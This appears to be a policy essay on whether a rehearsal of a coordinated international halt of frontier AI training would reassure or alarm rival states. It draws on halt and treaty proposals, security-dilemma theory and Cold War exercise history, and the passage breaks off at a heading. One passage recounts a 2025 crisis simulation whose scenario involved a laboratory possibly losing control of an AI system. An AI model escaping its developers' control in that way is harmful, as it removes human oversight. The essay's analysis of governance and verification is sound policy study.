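# Would rehearsing a coordinated AI halt reassure or alarm rival states?

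## What an AI halt drill is and how a rival could read it

An AI halt is a coordinated stop by several states to frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable new AI models. In a halt drill, those states would practise the steps of stopping together, then resume normal work when the exercise ended. Researchers have drafted detailed plans for a halt, but as of December 2026 no public record of an international drill has come to light.

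How other states would interpret such a drill depends a good deal on what a halt restricts. Training a large model takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, mostly in data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip), while a few of the same chips can run the finished model. A small number of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, which makes a halt feasible but also creates chokepoints (suppliers, facilities or controls through which one actor can stop others from training AI). A government that can halt training for safety can therefore use much the same tools to gain an advantage by stopping somebody else's training.

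### Why some want the means before the decision

The most developed plans for a halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand, from a "Halt", the global moratorium that might follow. They argue that a government can doubt a moratorium will ever be necessary and still want the Off Switch, because the power to monitor and restrict frontier AI work would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

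The argument for building a halt capability early is that some developments are hard to undo. Once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Published estimates of algorithmic progress collected by Barnett imply that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a limit on large clusters becomes less effective over time. Chips also spread through legal sales and smuggling. Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return before passing it.

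In the United States, it is unclear who has the authority to order even the domestic part of a coordinated halt. An executive order of June 2026 acknowledges the risks of frontier models, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that it does not specify who may order a deployment halted. A month later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

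In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed the tools for a halt and graded how ready each one is. They rated the crude tools as more ready than the finer ones. Governments could already track chip shipments, send inspectors into data centres, restrict chips at the level of the whole facility, and shut chip factories in a way that rivals could confirm from satellite images or electricity use. Chips that report their own location and hardware that enforces limits on its own use are among the less ready tools. The grades are the three researchers' own estimates, and the institute described the paper's ideas as preliminary. The grades still matter for a drill, because a state that wanted to rehearse today would have to use the crude tools. The crudest is to power the chips down and let inspectors from rival states look at them,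 which would also cut off everyone using existing models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by other researchers, sets out a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical size.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a draft treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training) and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and keep it in a monitored facility.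 Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many organisations besides the large AI companies.

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on compute would not by itself stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models under the cap. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research too. It also covers verification at length, which means checking by inspection, sensors or records that a state is keeping its commitments. Its drafters assume that Washington and Beijing would not trust each other's claims.

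They also don't expect an agreement to be signed soon. An appendix sketches a gradual start, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and limited sharing of information about chips and research. Later they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, and then test ways of verifying what chips are doing. The early steps are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a state's activity easier for rivals to interpret, such as giving advance notice of a military exercise. The appendix doesn't include a rehearsal of a halt, but one would fit most naturally beside the verification tests.

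The same text shows why a government might fear the rehearsal. Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and members would agree not to treat them as aggression. A state that withdrew would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and could still be targeted afterwards. Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think clear incentives deter better and written conditions make abuse less likely. Members may see this as ordinary enforcement, but a government that has not joined could fairly conclude that anyone practising the whole agreement is also practising an attack on its data centres.

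Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) also argue for preparation in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, but they are more pessimistic about politics. Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, they judge that competition between the United States and China makes binding agreement close to impossible until an AI crisis makes inaction more damaging. They argue that governments should use the time before then to draft treaties, build shutdown protocols, set up emergency lines modelled on the Cold War hotline, and hold scenario exercises that give officials "muscle memory". As a precedent for drafting treaties early, they cite a US-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, a class of gases, that was ready years before states agreed the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016.

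Their exercises concern AI crises in general, and a halt would be one of several possible responses. They think cross-border response teams have the best chance of working among states that already trust each other, and they name the EU, the G7, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership as starting points. That is probably realistic, but it means the teams most likely to rehearse would do so without China, which makes it harder for the drills to reassure Beijing.

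### Three kinds of drill and what an outsider sees

In a communications test, officials check whether the people who would have to agree to a halt can reach one another, whether the right person answers, and whether each side can tell a genuine message from a fake. The MIRI draft would give a state facing a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, and a test could time both responses. The test doesn't change any training runs. Participating governments learn who speaks for their counterparts and how quickly they respond. If the participants announce the communication line, other governments learn that it exists but little else.

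A tabletop exercise is a rehearsal in which officials talk through a scenario without switching anything off. It makes them discuss awkward questions, such as who gives the order, whether a company may contest it, and what would count as proof that the other side has stopped. Outsiders can often see the guest list and the press release, but seldom the scenario. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not disclose the simulated incident when it held an AI tabletop in June 2024, which is normal practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The same secrecy would do real damage in a halt tabletop, because a rival would know that a group of governments had met to practise stopping frontier training but would have to guess whose training they planned to stop.

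A live drill goes further by having companies stop real training runs for a set time. They would probably lose little, since developers save many checkpoints (stored copies of the half-trained model) and could restart from the latest one. They would mainly lose the use of expensive hardware during the drill.

A live drill also leaves physical traces. Scher and colleagues note that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents take up a lot of ground, have electrical substations and give off a distinctive heat signature. A rival with satellites might therefore see one cool down. It could not conclude much from a site that stayed warm, because running existing models for customers also produces heat. It would also miss any training on a cluster it had never identified. To show that all training had stopped, an organiser would have to switch off everything or let inspectors in, and inspectors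 may learn much more than whether the chips are idle.

In any of the three, a government may practise stopping its own companies or enforcing a halt on outsiders, such as by cutting off chip supplies to a state that refuses to stop or disabling that state's data centres. A tabletop exercise on either theme could look the same to outside observers.

### What governments and companies have rehearsed so far

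The AI exercises on record deal with emergencies other than a halt. At CISA's 2024 tabletop, more than 50 experts from the US government, foreign governments and private companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working out how to share information about an attack. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Both exercises concerned security incidents involving AI systems.

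A simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 came closer to a halt drill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how some participants played US agencies and others played China. They received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier laboratory might have lost control of an AI system, then signs of foreign interference, and then reports of a possible Chinese discovery of artificial general intelligence. The teams had to decide how to verify the intelligence, contain the system and respond proportionately. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The exercise tested crisis judgement at a symposium where attendees played the foreign roles, and no government practised a halt.

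The 2026 examples are similar. The United Nations' computing centre (UNICC, 2026) ran a tabletop exercise in Geneva on 6 May about an AI-driven cyber crisis that also involved misinformation and legal problems. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. For China, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, compute providers and government agencies run regular tabletop simulations, also for emergencies in general.

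*Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), a notice for a July 2026 session from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that tabletop exercises rehearse operational decisions but that nobody has an equivalent method for testing treaties and other governance frameworks. The session's organisers were promoting their own method, but the claim is true at least for halts, since none of these exercises rehearses an international one.

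### The security dilemma and costly signals

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, block trade and isolate colonies. German commerce and colonies were therefore at Britain's mercy in every quarrel, whatever British ministers intended. A state can likewise use a practised ability to stop frontier AI training to protect itself or to threaten a rival.

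Even states that want the same outcome can fail to reach it. Jervis borrows Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters would all eat best by catching a stag together but go after rabbits because each fears that another will leave first. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (2011) takes up his explanation of how states with compatible goals still end up in competition and at war. In Jervis's analysis, much depends on how much a state loses if it cooperates while the other side cheats. In a long halt that loss could be enormous, since a state that stopped while its rival trained in secret might never catch up. In a two-day drill it is close to nothing, because a cheat gains only two days. States that would not dare join a halt could therefore still take the risk of joining a short rehearsal.

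Jervis argues that the dilemma also eases when defensive postures look different from offensive ones. The halt proposals do badly by this standard. One option that Scher and colleagues mention but leave out of their draft is for American and Chinese officials to install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either side could permanently shut off the other's chips. This has some appeal as a mutual guarantee. But if only one side's switch works, that side has a weapon, and a rival could not tell the two cases apart by looking at the hardware from a distance.

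A state that means well can try to prove it with a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to perform. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that their own public will punish them for dropping. A live drill sinks costs in idle chips and delayed models. A public promise to repeat it every year under inspection would tie hands if the organiser's citizens cared enough to punish a retreat. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds and tests all four experimentally. In the experiments, high costs could make every kind of signal more credible, and low-cost signals could still gain credibility if the sender could later reduce the cost.

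Jervis's reasoning supports a short stop, because a state can join one without much fear of exploitation, whereas Fearon's supports a longer one, because a state that gives up little by stopping proves little about its intentions. Inspection may make a short stop more convincing, since a government with something to hide takes a risk by opening a data centre to a rival, even if the chips are idle for only a day. But an honest government with secrets worth keeping takes a risk too, which weakens the signal.

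### An illustrative calculation

The numbers that follow are invented to show the logic, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a rival gives a 50% chance that the organiser of a drill wants mutual safety (a sincere organiser) and a 50% chance that it wants an advantage (an insincere one). The rival sees a drill and revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × i)

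Here p is the rival's belief beforehand, s is the chance that a sincere organiser would hold this drill, and i is the chance that an insincere one would.

| Drill the rival sees | Sincere organiser would hold it (s) | Insincere organiser would hold it (i) | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Live stop of the organiser's own training, under rival inspection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
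| Drill of enforcement against outsiders | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |

For the tabletop, the rival's belief that the organiser is sincere comes to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35), or 53%. The rival has learned almost nothing, because a meeting requires little commitment and either sort of organiser would hold one. The live stop raises that belief to 83%, even though a sincere organiser would hold one only half the time. The result depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is five to one here. An enforcement drill has a ratio of one to three, which lowers the belief to 25%.

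These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A rival that starts at 10% instead of 50% ends at about 36% after the same inspected live stop, still thinking hostility more likely than not, and at 4% after an enforcement drill. The result also changes if the organiser stops training just after finishing a major model, when an insincere government could lose little by stopping. If that raises i from 0.1 to 0.4, the live stop takes an evenly balanced rival only to 56%. With i still at 0.1, an exercise that combined an inspected stop with enforcement practice would leave that rival at about 63%, if the two pieces of evidence were independent, so the enforcement practice would undo much of the reassurance from the stop.

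A rival can also learn from the absence of a live stop. If it had thought one possible and none took place, its belief would fall from 50% to about 36%. An organiser that runs only tabletop exercises because they seem harmless may be lowering that belief without noticing.

The calculation covers only what a rival believes about motives, but a drill can also change what the organiser is able to do and what everyone expects to happen next. A rival that became quite sure the organiser was sincere would have more reason to expect a real halt, and might decide to finish its largest training runs first. This is preemptive racing, which means speeding up development because a halt is expected. Barnett warns that states anticipating a global prohibition might stockpile compute beforehand. Finke sees a similar risk before a limit ends, because developers confident that it will lapse could use the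 remaining time to prepare a burst of work.

States have rehearsed wars and emergencies in view of their rivals for decades, and that record can test four claims about an AI halt drill. The first is that drills build confidence. If so, rivals that could watch or take part should have grown less suspicious and asked for more. The second is that drills signal hostility. If so, rivals should have responded with alerts, protests or exercises of their own, even when the organiser's purpose was defensive. The third is that drills expose chokepoints, largely regardless of the organiser's motive. They may show a rival which suppliers and controls could be used to shut it down, which would give it reason to replace them. The fourth is that drills provoke preemptive racing, which should appear as a rush of activity between the first sign of a stop and the stop itself.

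## Notified military exercises in Europe, 1975 to 2025

European governments have been announcing military exercises to their rivals for half a century, so their experience tests the claim that drills build confidence. They had good reason to start. An army that calls up reservists, moves tanks towards a border and sets up field headquarters for an exercise has done much of what it would do before an attack, and its neighbours may not be able to tell the difference until it is too late.

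In June 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, held an exercise called Šumava in Czechoslovakia, whose reforming government Moscow distrusted. Some Soviet units stayed for weeks after it ended. Further manoeuvres near the borders in July and August helped the Soviet Union and its allies assemble an invasion force, which crossed on the night of 20 August. No agreement at the time required any state to declare how many troops were taking part or when they would go home. The later rules had to guard against this kind of event, though the invasion isn't evidence against them because it happened before they existed.

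### From Helsinki to Vienna

The first notification rules came with the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, which the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania signed. The main one, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), was a commitment to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was voluntary. No state could demand an inspection, and the Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. In January 1976, a British minister said in a written answer that seven NATO exercises had been notified since Helsinki, including all those above the threshold (Hansard, 1976).

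Further progress took another decade. When talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, NATO proposed longer notice, lower thresholds, compulsory observers and on-site inspection, while the Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations. The two sides argued about this for 18 months. A summit between Reagan and Gorbachev then helped move the talks forward, and in late summer 1986 the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspectors on its territory. NATO settled the last dispute, over numbers, by accepting higher thresholds than it had wanted, as the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported. Delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September to keep to their deadline and finished the text three days later.

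The Stockholm Document doubled the notice period to 42 days, roughly halved the number of troops that required notice, and covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. It also required states to invite observers to larger exercises and to accept up to three inspections a year, with no more than one from the same country.

The Vienna Document of 1990 kept Stockholm's thresholds and let a state worried by unusual military activity demand an explanation within 48 hours, then call a meeting within another 48. The 1992 version lowered the thresholds for notice and observation. The current version dates from 2011 and applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) sets out its thresholds, which also count armoured vehicles and artillery. All these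 commitments are politically rather than legally binding, so a state can break them without breaking a treaty.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Size that requires observers | None (voluntary) | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
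| Inspections a state must accept | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year, plus visits to check declared data |

Landings from the sea and parachute drops have lower thresholds, because they are especially useful for a surprise attack.

### How notice is supposed to reassure

Under the Stockholm rules, each state sends the others a calendar by 15 November of the exercises it plans for the following year. An exercise of more than 40,000 troops may not take place unless it is in that calendar, and one of more than 75,000 must be announced a year earlier still. At least 42 days before the start, the organiser sends a standard form listing the exercise's purpose, the troop numbers for each country, the tanks and artillery, the map coordinates, and the dates of each phase, including the troops' return home.

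Exercise notifications give other governments a baseline. If the calendar lists 15,000 troops in one district in September, and satellites show 40,000 in another in March, those governments will ask why. Without the calendar, they might take the same pictures for an ordinary spring exercise.

Each state may then send two observers to compare the declaration with events on the ground. The host must give them a map and daily briefings, and let them see the main combat units and talk to commanders, though it may keep them out of sensitive sites. A state that suspects another of holding an undeclared exercise can request an inspection. The host must answer within 24 hours and admit the team within 36. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. A dispute over whether the request is justified cannot delay them.

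*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without quickly having to account for them and admit inspectors. It presented this as reducing the remote risk of surprise attack, a more modest benefit than trust. A government planning an invasion can submit a notification as easily as a peaceful government can, so a rival learns little about motives from receiving one. The rival learns much more when an exercise large enough to require notification begins without it.

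The thresholds also gave armies a reason to keep exercises just below them. Czechoslovak military writers complained that the number of NATO exercises large enough to require notice had fallen from 30 in 1986 to 17 in 1987, and that the West German army was keeping divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops. They saw this as an attempt to hide the real scale of the activity. They may have been right, but smaller exercises are also less useful as preparation for an attack, so the rules could have been working as intended even while making the other side suspicious.

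### Snap exercises and the numbers for Zapad 2017

The Stockholm Document exempts surprise readiness tests from the rule that states must notify their neighbours of exercises 42 days ahead, an exemption that later proved very convenient. If a commander orders an exercise without warning the troops, the state must notify its neighbours only when the exercise starts, and it needs to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The military reason is sound, since a test shows little about readiness if everyone has known about it for six weeks. The Vienna Document kept the exemption.

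Russia revived large "snap" exercises of this kind in 2013. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered one for about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, just as soldiers without insignia were taking control of Crimea. The exercise put a large force on alert near Ukraine during the seizure, and the exemption gave Russia a procedural excuse for not giving notice. This was especially bad for neighbouring states, which had no baseline for judging the exercise and very little time to build one.

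A state can use the exemption less aggressively. Belarus began a snap readiness exercise on 3 February 2025 and by the following day had voluntarily told the other Vienna Document states the exercise's purpose, timing and number of participants, according to BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025). BelTA is the Belarusian state news agency and had every reason to present this as openness. Still, Belarus showed that a government can surprise its own soldiers and inform its neighbours soon afterwards.

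In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad ("West"), a large exercise that Russia holds with Belarus every four years. This was just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers under the full Vienna rules. Before the exercise began, some Western officials expected as many as 100,000 troops. Part of the gap arose because the thresholds apply to troops in a single activity under a single command. A government can therefore run several linked exercises at once and count each one separately, while Western governments added up the exercises they considered linked.

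Predictions that Russian troops would stay in Belarus after the exercise proved wrong, and no attack followed. The exercise was much less dangerous than some had feared, but the declaration had done little to calm them. Declaring a number just under the limit probably made the organisers look less honest than declaring a larger one would have.

### The exercises before the invasion of Ukraine

The rules failed most seriously in 2021 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, many states tried to use the procedure for demanding explanations when Russia massed forces near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December. Inspections had been scarce since 2020, when many governments stopped hosting them, citing the pandemic. Some governments continued, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2020), which supports American bases during such visits, described an inspection involving the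 United States and Russia in northern Germany in August 2020.

American officers watched the Zapad exercise in September 2021. Less than five months later, Russia sent troops to Belarus for another joint exercise. *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025) puts the Russian contingent at nearly 30,000 and describes the exercise as cover for preparing the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 10 February 2022 the three Baltic states asked Belarus for figures. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Vienna Document*, Russia's ambassador maintained that the forces were too small to require notice. If Liang's figure is right, Russia had more than three times as many troops in Belarus as the 9,000 at which a single exercise requires notice.

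Ukraine made its own request to Russia on 11 February. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours or attend the meeting Ukraine then called for. On 20 February, when the exercise in Belarus was due to end, the Belarusian defence minister announced that the troops would remain, and four days later some of them advanced towards Kyiv.

The Vienna Document was somewhat useful here because it forced Russia either to explain itself or to refuse openly, and the refusal was evidence that it might invade. But the United States had been warning of an invasion for weeks based on its own intelligence, so the refusal added little for anyone who believed those warnings. The rules also relied on the suspected state to cooperate when it had least reason to, and gave Ukraine no way to make Russia answer, let alone withdraw.

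Once a state has used an exercise as cover for an invasion, its neighbours have good reason to place less trust in its next declaration about an exercise, even if that declaration is true.

### Zapad 2025 and the American observers

The next Zapad, in September 2025, was smaller, and Belarus invited foreign officers to observe it. Two American defence attachés attended on 15 September. Reuters' *US military confirms it sent observers to Russia-Belarus war games* (2025) reported that they were the first American officers to accept such an invitation since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Belarusian government's website, Belarus.by (2025), reported that representatives of 23 states attended, including the NATO members Türkiye and Hungary, and that the defence minister wanted the Americans to have the best seats and see everything that interested them.

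The Pentagon's spokesman described the US officers' visit to Zapad-2025 as part of a "distinguished visitor program" (Euromaidan Press, *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises in Belarus*, 2025), which suggests a guided showing rather than an inspection for undeclared forces. The exercise also had a threatening side. Liang reports that Belarusian and Russian forces practised launching tactical nuclear weapons, and that President Lukashenko confirmed this the day after the Americans' visit.

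In 2025 the official figure was higher than outside estimates, the reverse of 2017. Putin claimed 100,000 participants, while a Lithuanian deputy defence minister estimated 30,000. A Lithuanian intelligence official put the number in Belarus at about 8,000, of whom 2,000 were Russian. The organisers had understated the force in 2017, which kept the reported number below a threshold. Overstating it in 2025 may have made Russia look stronger while it was fighting in Ukraine. Neighbours could not safely use the official figure as a baseline in either year.

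Poland was not reassured. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called Zapad 2025 "very aggressive" despite its limited size, and Poland held its own exercise the same month with more than 30,000 troops. Poland's response is what we would expect if drills signal hostility, but an exercise of that size takes months to plan, and Poland may have wanted it anyway. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) had argued beforehand that Belarus was using calming language to undermine Western concerns, and pointed out that Belarus was also accusing Poland of planning an attack. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) judged that Russia uses these exercises to intimidate the West and succeeds.

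Washington and Warsaw reacted very differently to the same event. Poland borders Belarus and has more to fear from a surprise attack. The United States was also improving its relations with Minsk. A few days before the visit, an American envoy had announced that Belarus would release 52 political prisoners in return for relief from some sanctions on its airline. The Pentagon said it had accepted the invitation because of recent productive contacts between the two countries (Meduza, 2025), so in this case better relations came before the observation.

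A year later, Belarus was still not fully open about its exercises. Thomas (2026) reported in *Belarus holds military drills around the Suwalki Gap* that it held drills with tank and mechanised units near Poland and Lithuania in September 2026 without disclosing how many people were taking part.

### Whether notice caused trust or followed from it

Von Arx (2012), writing from inside the OSCE process in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, called the Vienna Document a success story with a high level of implementation. Von Arx was in a position to know how many forms and visits the rules produced, but a state can send every form on time and still distrust the recipient.

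The order of events mostly supports the view that trust, or at least a political decision to seek it, came first. The Stockholm talks were stuck until Soviet policy changed under Gorbachev, and the lower thresholds of 1992 came after the Cold War ended. According to the Arms Control Association, later attempts to update the rules failed because Russia and the NATO states never wanted changes at the same time. Russia proposed changes before 2014, but the United States and its allies were uninterested, partly because Russia had suspended its commitments under a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. When NATO members became interested later in the decade, Russia first demanded an end to what it called containment.

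The Soviet Union did, however, accept inspections of military exercises under the Stockholm rules in 1986, and much more intrusive inspections of missile sites in 1987, under its treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles. Experience with the smaller step may have made the larger one easier. But Gorbachev's wish for better relations would explain both steps, so it is hard to tell whether the Soviet Union would have signed the missile treaty without the Stockholm rules.

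The procedures can keep officials talking even between hostile neighbours. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a German political foundation, reports that after Zapad 2025 a Belarusian defence official said Belarus had asked Poland to explain Polish military activity, had received a reply and saw the reply as an opening for constructive conversation. This is weak evidence from an interested party, but it fits the rest of the record, in which notice helps states that already want to avoid a misunderstanding and does little to restrain a state that is planning an attack.

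### What a halt drill could copy

The organiser of an AI halt drill could reuse the notification paperwork for military exercises almost unchanged. It could publish a calendar a year ahead and give 42 days' notice of the companies, sites and hours involved. The notice should also state whether the exercise includes any action against outsiders, such as cutting off their chip supplies, because a rival would most want to know that.

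The government could also improve on the snap exemption by telling rivals the date of a drill in confidence without telling its own companies, though it would have to accept the risk of a leak. A drill may need some surprise because a company that knows the date can arrange its training runs around it.

Rivals would also need a fixed end time, given that troops stayed on after exercises in 1968 and 2022. A government that halted its own companies' AI training for longer than planned would mostly hurt itself, but if it practised blocking chip exports and then left the block in place, rivals would face a real export ban. The notice should therefore give the hour each restriction lifts, and outsiders should be able to confirm that it has.

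A rival cannot judge how much AI training has stopped unless it knows how much normally takes place, and that baseline would be much harder to provide. States that participate in the Vienna Document tell each other every year where their units are and what weapons they hold, and they visit one another to check. The United States and China have no known equivalent for AI clusters.

A halt drill would also be harder for observers to verify than a military exercise. Observers can see a tank column from the air, and they can confirm part of a declaration by counting 13,000 soldiers in a field. In a halt drill, the organiser declares that AI activity has stopped, which neither satellite pictures nor a visit to one idle data centre can confirm. The Stockholm compromise, which let observers into the field but kept them out of sensitive installations, would not help much, because most of what a rival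 would need to examine in a data centre is sensitive.

The timetable would also have to change. Admitting inspectors within 36 hours works for an armoured division, which cannot easily disappear in that time. A developer can save and stop a training run far more quickly, then restart it after the inspectors have left. Inspectors would have to be in place before the drill began, or have records that the operator could not alter. A 48-hour deadline for answering questions would be too long for a two-day drill, which could end before the answer arrived, so officials would need an open line throughout.

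Finally, the organiser would have to avoid another argument like the one over 12,700 troops. If a drill applied only to training runs above a certain size, a developer might divide its work into smaller runs, and rivals would dispute which runs belonged together. Stopping everything at the declared sites would remove that dispute but also interrupt people using the finished models that run there.

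## Able Archer 83: a rehearsal that may have been mistaken for an attack

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and combat units stay where they are. It rehearsed how commanders would ask for permission to use nuclear weapons, receive it and pass on the order. European notification rules applied to troops in the field, and this exercise used hardly any. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack.

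### What NATO rehearsed

Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, published NATO's summary of the exercise scenario. "Orange", a thinly disguised Warsaw Pact, had already attacked "Blue", or NATO, with chemical weapons when the exercise opened on 7 November. NATO's supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons that day. A first round of simulated strikes on Eastern Europe failed to stop Orange, so the commander requested a second round late on 9 November and received approval the next afternoon. The staffs simulated the second round on the morning of 11 November, and the exercise ended on schedule.

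NATO ran Able Archer every year and Soviet intelligence routinely watched it, but the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. A British report, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, describes substantial changes to the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier scenarios had opened with NATO forces already at General Alert, but in 1983 messages sent beforehand simulated a staged move from normal readiness to General Alert. Some staff moved to an alternate war headquarters and wore gas masks. Officers several times mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", and the US Air Force later worried that Soviet listeners might have taken the word literally. Even so, the script contained less nuclear action than in previous years.

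Able Archer was also the final exercise in a much larger series, Autumn Forge, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. Observers in Moscow therefore saw real troops arrive before the headquarters began practising nuclear release.

The exercise came at a bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in October the United States had invaded Grenada. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. With so little warning, a government that waited to be sure of an attack might lose the chance to respond.

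### The evidence of alarm

The story first reached the public through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He recalled an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and inferred that Moscow feared a countdown to a first strike. He connected the telegram with RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. RYaN certainly existed. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research organisation that campaigns for the release of government records, published a 1981 speech in which Andropov, then head of the KGB, told officers that their main objective was to detect such preparations in time. In February 1983 KGB headquarters warned its stations abroad that an attack might be disguised as military manoeuvres.

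Soviet air activity provides better evidence. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reviewed the episode using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report after a 12-year effort to get it released. The board found that the Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board called the military reaction unparalleled in scale and thought the exercise might have put relations on a "hair trigger".

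The board was less certain about what the Soviet commanders were thinking. It had little doubt that Able Archer worried them but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". Jones and colleagues leave out this qualification when they quote the passage.

The board had taken up the question because of a memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe in 1983. The memorandum appears in a second State Department *Editorial Note*, in an appendix to the official American history. Perroots described intercepted orders that put Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on alert from the evening of 2 November. Each regiment was to arm one squadron, or at least 108 aircraft in total if the order applied everywhere. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and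 Perroots's analysts concluded that its crews were loading weapons they had never loaded before. Another intelligence report, in December, described a Soviet air army preparing for "immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Perroots also pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing of this alert. Gordievsky's account therefore can't confirm it, but the evidence for it doesn't depend on his memory.

Soviet officials said publicly that they were worried. In November 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for war. These public statements are weak evidence of real fear, because Moscow was campaigning against the Pershing missiles and benefited from looking frightened. But the same complaint appeared in a confidential article in a General Staff journal in February 1984, where it had much less value as propaganda.

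### The case against a war scare

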